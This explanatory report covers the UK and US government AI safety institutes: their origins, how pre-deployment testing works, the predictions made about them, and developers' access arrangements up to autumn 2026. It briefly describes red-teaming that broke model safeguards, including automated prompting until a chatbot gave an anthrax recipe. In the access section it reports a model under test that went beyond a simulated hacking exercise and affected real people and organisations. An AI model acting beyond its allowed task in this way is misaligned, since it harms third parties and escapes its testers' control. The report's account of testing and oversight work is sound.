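# Government AI safety institutes: what was predicted of them and what they became

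## What the government AI institutes are and how they came about

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test the most capable AI models and tell ministers, and usually the developers, what those models can do. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two within about a week of each other in autumn 2023. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and describes itself on its website as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical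 standards.

Both bodies concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, though the boundary is loose. The UK institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), calls the term contested and also includes narrow systems with high potential for harm in the institute's scope. American officials at first used a more technical term, "dual-use foundation model". *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), by the law firm Covington, summarises the definition as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It adds that it was not yet clear exactly how the government would decide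 which models qualified.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

In 2023 most serious testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and the British founding paper acknowledged that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made this the centre of his case for a public tester. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, argued that developers did not always understand what their models might become capable of, that they were competing to build the best model fastest, and that the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also made a narrower and probably stronger argument, that a tester judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon needs to know which steps are hard. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, so even a fully independent private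 auditor might be unable to write the test.

Sunak proposed a testing capability inside government rather than a law, asking how Parliament could write sensible rules for something it did not yet fully understand. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, connected this choice to an old problem in technology policy called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, lawmakers know too little about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they know enough, people and firms depend on it and it is hard to change. Public testing is an attempt to learn about those effects earlier.

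Before the institute opened, government researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. This early evidence was thin, and a question set of that size cannot show that a novice could make anything dangerous, but the rise shows how quickly an official's impression of the technology could go out of date.

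### From taskforce to institute

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in April 2023 with £100 million and modelled on the pandemic-era Vaccine Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, was appointed chair and would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). Ministers wanted the taskforce to test AI, but also to help Britain adopt it and find uses for it in public services. On 7 September they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as "a start-up inside government" with a mission to build a research team able to evaluate risk at the frontier. When the taskforce became the institute two months later, it kept the research team and its evaluations, while the work on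 adoption stayed in the department.

On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, governments and developers agreed a statement on testing models before and after release. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* presented it as a move away from leaving the companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, welcomed the institute and said it was critical that governments be able to measure models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also praised the launch.

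The American institute began differently, with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, NIST's main tasks under the order, due within 270 days, were to produce guidelines for developing AI safely, start work on benchmarks for auditing what models can do, and write guidance for developers on testing their own models by attacking them. In the same week, the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced an institute within NIST to support the department's duties under the order.

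The two remits overlapped, but on paper the British one centred on testing models and the American one on developing standards. British officials put evaluations first among the institute's three functions, ahead of safety research and the exchange of information. The American announcement also mentioned evaluating the most advanced models, but the specific tasks it listed were to help develop standards for safety and testing, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide test environments in which researchers could evaluate risks. Neither government passed a law to create its body. The US centre continued to operate after President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025.

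### How a pre-deployment test runs

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes the institute's procedure and is the source for most of what follows.

The process starts with a voluntary agreement, since no general law obliged a developer to hand an unreleased model to either body. The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, set out a framework for access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The testers cannot examine everything, so they then have to choose. In early 2024 the UK institute ranked models by likely risk, which it judged roughly by the computing power used to train them and how accessible they were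 expected to be.

Staff do much of the work before the model arrives. They write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report, and senior researchers review them. The institute compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a method before seeing the data. It works this way partly because a launch may be days or weeks away when access begins.

The testers also need more than the version the public will use. A model's safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make it refuse harmful requests or block them, but a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. The UK institute therefore asks for a "helpful-only" version, without the training to refuse, and for the means to switch off the other safeguards. It also tests the version with safeguards, to learn how well they work. In work with the company Faculty AI before the Bletchley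 summit, basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.

Testing proper goes in tiers, at least in the ideal version that the institute sketched in 2024:

- The first tier is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The model answers question sets, and a second model grades the answers against experts' marking guides. In agent tests the model gets software tools and has to finish a task of many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system. Later tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which staff can safely measure hacking ability.
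- If those results suggest a relevant jump in ability, staff spend another one to two weeks on tailored attacks and some red-teaming. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before others do.
- Large jumps or worrying findings lead to full red-teaming by outside or in-house experts, and perhaps to a human uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search. This can take several weeks.

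All of these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and computing to draw out the most a model can do. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough. To draw out more, testers can rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, or build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model use files or the internet and try repeatedly. In 2024 the institute admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much as a determined attacker might. Testers can also overstate a model's ability if they tune their method on the tasks they later score, so they use separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

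The results then go to the developer, before release if time allows, and inform government officials. The AI Security Institute's 2025 post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says the work is meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. OpenAI has described fixes that resulted from such work with both bodies.

After that, the developer decides whether to release the model. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, leaves that choice with the developer. CIO Dive reported that the order set up a process for the government to request up to 30 days of early access to certain powerful models, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points to possible gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

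### Testers, standards bodies and regulators

A tester measures a product and reports the result. A standards body writes methods and requirements that others may adopt. A regulator has legal power over companies. A regulator that can stop, delay or set conditions on a product's release is also a gatekeeper.

One agency can combine these jobs, as car safety shows. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, makes the comparison with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs cars carrying crash-test dummies into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. It does not approve each new car before sale. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting the standards, and the agency can order a recall later. Drug law is stricter, because a company generally may not sell a new medicine in the United States until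 the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the evidence and approved it. Testing AI also differs from testing cars in that a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, while an unreleased model exists only on machines its developer controls.

At first, the UK institute's only role was to test AI systems. Its founding paper says, "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." The paper adds that the institute would not label any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions, and that its evaluations were not pass/fail tests. Three months later the institute called itself a "secondary check". Its staff have also justified this limited role on scientific grounds, because in 2024 they thought evaluation was too immature to support certification.

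The founding paper's description of the institute's role rules out any power to decide which AI systems can be released, although some of the political language could be taken as promising one. Sunak spoke of working with partners so that AI systems would be "safe before they are released", and the paper anticipated companies "taking action where governments identify potential risks", but officials attached no power to either phrase.

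The American announcement had no such disclaimer, but it gave the institute no power over releases either. The Biden order came closest to compulsion, by setting a reporting requirement for dual-use foundation models. The US centre now does both testing and standards work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and help for industry with voluntary standards.

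### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

Unless a line names another source, the dates come from the AI Security Institute's list of posts, NIST's news page and the documents above.

- **November 2023:** Britain launches its institute at Bletchley Park on the 2nd; the US Commerce Department announces its own the same week.
- **5 February 2024:** The UK institute reports that it has begun pre-deployment testing.
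- **2 April 2024:** The two institutes agree to test models jointly.
- **May 2024:** At the Seoul summit the US Department of Commerce announces plans for a global network of institutes.
- **29 August 2024:** NIST announces the first US testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **19 November 2024:** The institutes publish a joint pre-deployment test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
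- **18 December 2024:** They publish a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
- **14 February 2025:** The UK institute replaces "Safety" with "Security" in its name.
- **June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-establishes the US institute as CAISI.
- **18 December 2025:** The UK institute presents its first Frontier AI Trends Report, on two years of tests.
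- **May 2026:** More US developers agree to submit models before release, according to *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **July 2026:** The US centre's director resigns after three months, as reported by Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*.
- **4 August 2026:** The UK institute discloses that models under test acted against real people and organisations, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).
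- **Late September 2026:** President Trump announces a voluntary safety pact and renames AI "Super Intelligence", as described in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).
- **12 October 2026:** News breaks of a plan to move three officials of the renamed US centre, in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- **8 November 2026:** The Associated Press reports that the centre's officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office.
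- **December 2026:** The US centre has draft guidance on measuring uplift open for comment until 22 February 2027.

Singapore also set up a national testing body in 2023, and Canada and Australia have since founded AI safety institutes that partner with the British one.

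## What skeptics and proponents predicted

Most of what people said about the institutes in 2023 and 2024 comes down to five claims. Supporters expected a public body that could find out what a new model was able to do before its release. Some people also wanted it to have the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Skeptics doubted that a government body would get access to the models, have the expertise to test them, or have any authority over what happened next. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a body can test models very well and still have no authority. British ministers said they were building roughly that kind of body, so a critic who complained about missing powers and an official who promised good tests could both be right.

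### The promise of a competent tester

Rishi Sunak's forecast is the easiest to check because he gave a date. Closing the Bletchley summit on 2 November, he said the institute would be ready to "assess the next generation of models before they are deployed next year" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*). Data Center Dynamics' *AI Safety Institute will work with others round the world, says Sunak* also quotes him as saying that the institute had "a significant amount of funding" and was attracting "the best and the brightest".

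It is less clear what the companies had promised. Sunak called the deal a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing models before release, which leaves open how many models, how early and with what kind of access. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, summarised it as developers agreeing to submit their models. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) went further and described a commitment by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic to give the UK institute pre-release access to their latest models. Sunak's wording supports only the weakest of these readings, and which one is right determines whether a company that later held back a model broke its promise.

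Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, based his optimism on hiring. When he arrived in June 2023, one of the department's roughly 1,500 civil servants was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce reported a team with more than 50 years of combined experience and planned to grow it tenfold again. Total years of experience is a loose measure, and almost any hiring would have multiplied a base of three. Hogarth also set the more demanding goal of giving government researchers the same resources for safety work that they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. He said the companies had already committed to "deep model access".

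American officials were more modest at first. At the Bletchley summit, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called voluntary measures combined with reporting requirements "an important step" (*Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). Officials' ambitions had grown by the following summer. In June, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, told an industry audience that it would be an "entirely new U.S. government capacity" for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Washington Technology's *Balancing innovation and safety* (2024). *US AI Safety Institute positioned to start testing top firms' advanced models* (Brody, 2024) reported on 31 July that Kelly aimed to begin these tests "in the months ahead".

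In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), the transcript of an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, Kelly argued, like Sunak, that the government had its own security expertise to draw on. She added that companies and nonprofits were each developing their own practices and that someone had to set a common standard. She also said that all the leading developers had committed to work with the institute on tests. Four weeks later NIST announced its first signed agreements, with two companies, so she presumably meant looser commitments.

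### Doubts about expertise and money

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said of AI that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". Hogarth quoted the remark in his first report and replied that it could not be true if society was to get through this period successfully. This is a weak argument, because government expertise could be necessary and still be missing, but Hogarth used it mainly as a reason to recruit.

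Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted regulation but raised a similar worry on 16 May, when he chaired a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he warned the company witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em".

Supporters of the institutes largely agreed with skeptics that talent was scarce and expensive, but the two sides disagreed about whether a sense of public service, good access and quick hiring could make up for it. In his second report, in autumn 2023, Hogarth said the taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because of the pay and prestige of the big laboratories (Computer Weekly, *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*). The trade body techUK welcomed the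 British launch but said it was vital that the institute have the computing power and skills it needed (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). A year later, Haven (2024) pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that leading researchers in the private sector could earn nearly $1 million a year.

Doubts about money were more concrete in the United States. In March 2024 the Washington Post reported on conditions at NIST, the new institute's home. The Daily Caller News Foundation's summary of the report lists black mould, repeated blackouts, leaks, floods and minimal staff at the campuses in Maryland and Colorado, based on accounts from more than a dozen current and former employees, Biden administration officials and others. Another summary, Business of Tech's *NIST Struggles with Budget Cuts Amid Growing AI Safety Responsibilities* (2024), described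 a "skeletal staff". Data Center Knowledge ran the headline *This Agency Is Tasked With Keeping AI Safe. Its Offices Are Crumbling*. The Post made no forecast, but readers could easily draw one from the conditions it described.

NIST's shortage of people probably mattered much more than the state of its buildings. Testers can examine a language model over a network, so a leaking laboratory in Colorado has little bearing on how well they do it. The American Institute of Physics reported that NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told a congressional committee she had frozen hiring, taken on fewer students and postdoctoral researchers and reduced some programmes after Congress cut the agency's 2024 budget.

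Marc Warner ran Faculty AI, the company that had helped the UK institute break models' safeguards. He thought the institute had made a "really great start", but in February 2024 he told The Guardian that the government could end up "on the hook" for examining a great many models, and that it could build up a backlog because it lacked the capacity to reach them all fast enough. He wanted the institute to write standards for red-teaming that other governments and companies could apply, so that the testing of each new model would not have to fall to the institute. Warner's firm knew the work first-hand, and it might also have gained from a market in which private companies tested to a government standard.

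He predicted a backlog if the institute tried to test everything, and within days it confirmed that it would not. A weakness of his proposal is that somebody has to know how to test a new kind of model before anyone can write a standard for it, and in early 2024 few people did. Kelly gave much the same reason for keeping testing, research and guidance together in one institute.

### Doubts about access and about the tests themselves

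The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI and data affect society, published the most developed skeptical case, *Safety first?*, in May 2024. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who worked on evaluations in companies, universities and civil society, and to experts on safety in other industries. The post noted press reports that three of the four main developers had not given the UK AI Safety Institute the early access it had asked for. Its more lasting argument was that access would be limited even when developers granted it. Testers usually sent prompts through an API and could not inspect the training data. Without that data, the researchers argued, it is very hard to tell whether a model has dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

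They had doubts about the tests too:

- A developer can train a model on the questions that testers will ask, or choose the tests that flatter it.
- Small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably, so results for one version may not hold for the version people use. The post called this a "bait-and-switch" risk.
- Safety depends on the setting. A regulator judging a drug or an aircraft engine knows fairly well how people will use it, while the same language model may end up in a search engine, a tutoring app or a government office.

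Two months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) examined the evaluation of these general models at greater length. It concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot establish on their own that a product is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

The argument about settings is persuasive for products, but it is less relevant to the question the UK institute had put first, which was whether a model can help someone with the difficult steps of making a pathogen. That depends mostly on the model and much less on the app around it. The problem of versions is more serious for both purposes, because a developer may keep training a model until days before its launch. Some people inside the companies also had doubts. In April 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult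 to implement" (quoted in Haven).

### Doubts about authority

The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that no safety institute could block a release or attach conditions to one. It called a testing regime "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers", and compared the existing system to drug testing in which the manufacturer sets all the standards and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It wanted Parliament to give the UK institute and other regulators the power to demand models, training data and documents, and to block models or products that appeared too unsafe. It expected this to be expensive, because established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that an industry levy might have to cover part of the bill.

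No one disputed that the tests lacked legal power, but this objection also predicts that such tests will achieve little, which could turn out to be wrong. Developers have their own reasons to fix a flaw that a government tester shows them, including their reputation, their customers and the fear of stricter law. If they regularly fix such flaws, testing has some value even without the power to refuse approval.

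Haven saw the same gap but was more hopeful. She judged the American agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on transparency, expertise, accountability and implementation, and called accountability "the missing link". NIST's announcement did not specify which findings would require action or what would happen to a company that ignored the results. But she thought the arrangement could become firmer, and that an agency with practice in testing would be ready if the law ever required it.

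### Doubts about independence

At the May 2023 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley argued that federal agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He preferred to let people who suffered harm sue the companies. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry who testified, feared a regime that looked active but changed nothing, while its costs kept small competitors out. Both were speaking of a regulator, but a tester that relies on voluntary access may be even more exposed to capture, because a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating. Many evaluators had already told the Ada Lovelace researchers that testing practice suited companies better than it suited the public or regulators.

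Some people in the United States also expected political pressure. In late 2024, after Donald Trump's election victory, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought that many Republicans saw AI safety as a progressive cause or a form of censorship. However, he argued that a Republican administration would allow a focus on major risks that had been impossible under Democrats, and he noted that NIST had admirers in both parties. In February 2025, Fortune reported plans to dismiss as many as 500 NIST staff and judged the US institute "effectively done for". If this meant that the institute would disappear, it was wrong.

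### Did anyone predict a gatekeeper?

Altman made the clearest call for a body with power over releases at the Senate hearing, almost six months before either institute existed. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day, Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results.

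He was less specific about which models the scheme should cover. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but that he would prefer one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating what people believe. He wanted the scheme for when developers approached artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with abilities about as broad as a person's, and said the models of 2023 did not need it.

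Marcus wanted something closer to the Food and Drug Administration. A developer would have to make the case that a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and qualified outside scientists would judge that case before wide release. The agency could recall a model afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM at first resisted a new agency and argued that existing regulators should control particular uses of AI, though she softened her position somewhat later in the hearing.

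The witnesses were recommending a body that Congress would have had to create by law, not predicting what the institutes would do. When the UK institute opened in November, Altman's statement for the launch praised what it could contribute to measuring risks and did not mention licences. By May 2025 he was telling senators that he wanted regulation that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as worlds away from his earlier appearance. The Ada Lovelace Institute kept asking for powers over model releases in 2024 because the UK institute did not have them.

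Among officials, Sunak came closest to making a forecast when he told reporters at Bletchley that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", quoted in Newswav's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*. He expected the testing to supply evidence for those rules, but he did not say the institute would enforce them. Kelly ruled out that role for her own institute in July 2024, saying "we're not a regulatory organization", and presented this as an advantage because it let the institute move quickly. Rob Reich, who joined the US institute early on, recalls in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that its main purpose was to design and run the tests under voluntary commitments the White House had already negotiated with companies.

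The idea of a gatekeeper was therefore mostly a wish and, to some extent, an impression that other people formed. News reports said that the British institute would "vet" models, which suggests a power to reject them. Complaints that public testing would slow innovation make most sense if one imagines such a power, but they are hard to attribute to anyone. In 2026, Eastern Eye recalled critics who had thought the institute might slow innovation or duplicate the companies' work, but it named none of them. Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) reported that a House of Lords committee had accused the government in early 2024 of concentrating on AI safety at the expense of innovation. That complaint was about the government's priorities and did not depend on believing that the institute could stop a release.

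The charge that government testing would duplicate companies' own work deserved an answer. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release, had brought in outside experts for red-teaming and had let the nonprofit Alignment Research Center examine whether the model could act autonomously. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly at CSIS, asked her why the government needed testers if companies already had good reason to make their products safe. She replied that the stakes were too high to leave to companies and that public safety is a core job of government. She also pointed to the expertise of other agencies, which was the stronger part of her answer. On tests that don't need that expertise, a public tester may well repeat the company's work, and the case for it then rests on having someone other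 than the company check.

### Five yardsticks

The table compares these claims with the record. A hit means that an institute did what its supporters hoped, and a miss means that the skeptics were right.

| Yardstick | Hit | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Leading developers hand over most major models before release, early enough and openly enough for the planned tests | Developers often withhold models until launch, or allow only the access an ordinary customer has |
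| Resources | The institute has the staff, money and computing power to test the leading models on time, year after year | Cuts, unfilled posts or a backlog stop it from testing models that developers offer |
| Testing skill | Testers find serious abilities or weaknesses that the developer had missed, and later evidence confirms them | Tests mostly repeat the developer's own results, or miss abilities that soon appear in use |
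| Influence over release | Developers change a model's safeguards, release date or terms of access because of the findings | Developers release models unchanged whatever the testers find |
| Independence | The institute chooses its own tests and can publish unwelcome results | Developers or ministers steer the tests or suppress the results |

Resources and testing skill are separate because a well-funded body can still test badly. Hogarth's goal of matching the companies' resources would be too strict a yardstick, since a tester can find a flaw with far fewer resources than it takes to build a model. Influence over release counts as a hit in the table if a developer fixes a problem after a test. Being a true gatekeeper is a higher bar, since it requires the power to overrule the developer. Skill will be the hardest to judge from outside because an institute cannot list the problems it missed.

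The predictions may also hold up differently for the two bodies, and a forecast about one should not count against the other. Sunak's 2024 deadline applied only to the British institute, and the Post's report concerned only NIST.

A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. Hogarth used Schmidt's remark to argue for hiring. Reports about NIST's buildings drew attention in Washington to the agency's needs, and its director asked for more money for repairs and AI standards in the next budget request. If the UK institute never built up the backlog Warner described, he may have been wrong about the danger, or the institute may have avoided a backlog by testing fewer models. Promises can work similarly, since a company will find it more awkward to turn away a tester its chief executive has publicly welcomed. A warning that somebody acted on should therefore count as sound if the danger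 was real when it was given, even if the predicted failure never came.

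## Access to models before release

An institute needs a model early enough for the test results to matter, but timing is only one part of access. An institute might receive a model months before release but be unable to turn off its safeguards, or it might receive a version without safeguards but have only two days to test it.

### What a developer hands over

Government institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. By May 2026 the US centre had announced agreements with five companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The UK institute also depends on voluntary cooperation, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that making it mandatory would take legislation. Outsiders know the terms mostly from announcements and press interviews, which describe some parts much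 better than others.

Developers "frequently" give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's announcement of the three newest agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). British testers also attack models with the safeguards on. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes four of them using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe for anthrax.

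NIST says only that this happened "frequently", so in some cases the US centre may have had just the protected version. A low score would then be weaker evidence that the model is harmless.

It is less clear whether testers get the finished model. An early version gives them more time but may differ from what the public receives, while the final version may arrive only days before the launch. Testers could examine both, but they would have to do much of the work twice. NIST's announcement does not specify which version the US centre should get.

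Testers have little time before a model's release. Under the UK institute's 2024 plan, testing a model that raised concerns at every stage would take well over a month. The US government can request 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409, which would be enough for little more than the automated tests and tailored attacks in the UK plan. Testers have sometimes published much faster. The UK institute released its findings on Anthropic's first Mythos model six days after the company announced it in April 2026, though the institute may already have had the model for some time.

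During a test, the model usually stays on its developer's servers and the testers reach it over a network, while running the tasks and simulated targets on their own computers. In August 2026 the UK institute disclosed an incident caused by the testers' side of this arrangement. It had given Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice in cyber tests at the time. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves the connection open by default.

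A company that runs the model during testing can in principle record whatever testers type into it, including any secrets in their questions. The American agreements of 2026 provide for testing in classified environments, which should reduce this risk. NIST does not explain whether developers install their models on government machines for these tests or use some other method.

Companies mostly withhold information about how they made the model. The UK institute's researchers "do not receive information about how top AI models are trained and created", according to The Star. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, told the same reporter that she was kept up at night by how slowly governments respond compared with the speed of the technology. The missing information makes that problem worse, because testers who cannot see the training data cannot check whether it included their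 questions, and they may mistake memorized answers for skill.

Testers who access a model over a network do not have its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, study its inner workings and train it further. Without them, testers can do these things only as far as the developer allows. Developers have good reason to guard the weights, since a thief who copies them has the model permanently, and a copy in a government office would be another target. The companies' own security may also be inadequate. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, told The Guardian in October 2026 that it would not stop a hostile country from stealing the models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

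The UK institute seems to see some things that ordinary customers do not. One of its job advertisements, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes a possible project on chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The researcher would use the institute's "unique access" to compare how easily people can monitor this reasoning in different companies' models. Developers often show customers only a summary of the reasoning, so the phrase probably means that the institute can read more of it.

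### A slow start, 2023 and 2024

The agreement at Bletchley Park in November 2023 did not settle most of these details. In February 2024 the UK institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, but in April Politico reported that most of the leading developers were not giving the institute access before release. Both reports can be true, because testing could begin with only one cooperative company.

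Developers gave few outsiders access to their models in this period, so the institute's difficulty probably had little to do with its being British or part of a government. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticised the industry as a whole for this. A commenter from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, wrote that it wanted to test models for dangerous biological abilities before release, and hoped the US government would make companies allow this. Otherwise, SecureBio would have to arrange it with each company.

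The same commenter was disappointed by the promises that companies had made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies had agreed to consider, "as appropriate", the results of evaluations by independent third parties, "their home governments" and "other bodies their governments deem appropriate". The UK government is not the home government of American companies, so, read literally, the wording meant that the UK institute qualified to test their models only if it counted as an independent third party or if American officials approved of it. This hardly mattered while the two governments were testing models together, but it mattered a good deal in 2026.

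The first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were more definite because they covered major new models both before and after release. Access after release is useful because developers may change a released model and users find abilities that nobody thought to test. The word "major" left some room for argument about which models counted.

Before the end of the year, the British and American institutes published results from their joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They tested both models before release and published the reports afterward.

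Sunak's promise of tests before release in 2024 therefore held for at least two important models, with a few weeks to spare. It is hard to tell how much the American agreements helped the UK institute, which had by then been asking for access for most of a year. Anthropic and OpenAI may have found it easier to admit testers from both governments together than to give access to a foreign government alone, or they may have become more used to outside testing.

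### New terms in Washington, 2025 and 2026

The American agreements outlasted the administration that signed them, though in revised form. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that work with Anthropic and OpenAI was continuing under "updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

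NIST did not list the changes, but the emphasis moved from AI safety research in the 2024 announcement to national security testing in the new one. The new announcement's stated aims include voluntary improvements to products and a clear view of how countries compare in AI. Evaluators from across the government may now take part in the tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. A company that signs with the centre may therefore be showing its model to officials from other departments too, but it has one main office to deal with, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the centre the industry's primary contact in government for testing commercial AI.

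By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. That is about two a month over the 20 months since the first agreements. The figure may overstate pre-deployment testing, because NIST did not break it down and gave it straight after a sentence that covered tests before release, assessments after release and other research.

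Axios noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the administration was considering more oversight of AI, possibly including clearance of new models before release. The companies almost certainly began negotiating their agreements before those reports, but a developer that expects stricter rules has an extra reason to make a voluntary arrangement work.

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it withheld the model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, took this as a sign of how much people trusted the institute. Canada, France, Japan and several other countries had set up similar bodies by then, but none of these received the model for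 testing.

In June the US government effectively barred non-US nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model for general release (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*). On its face, the ban applied to British officials too. The Commerce Department worried that users could get around the models' guardrails, according to Jones (2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The government later lifted the ban, but Jones adds that the episode left people afraid of losing access to the best models without warning.

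### The interruption of autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for approved partners only. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the company had not submitted it to the UK institute, although American testing organisations had received it. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing.

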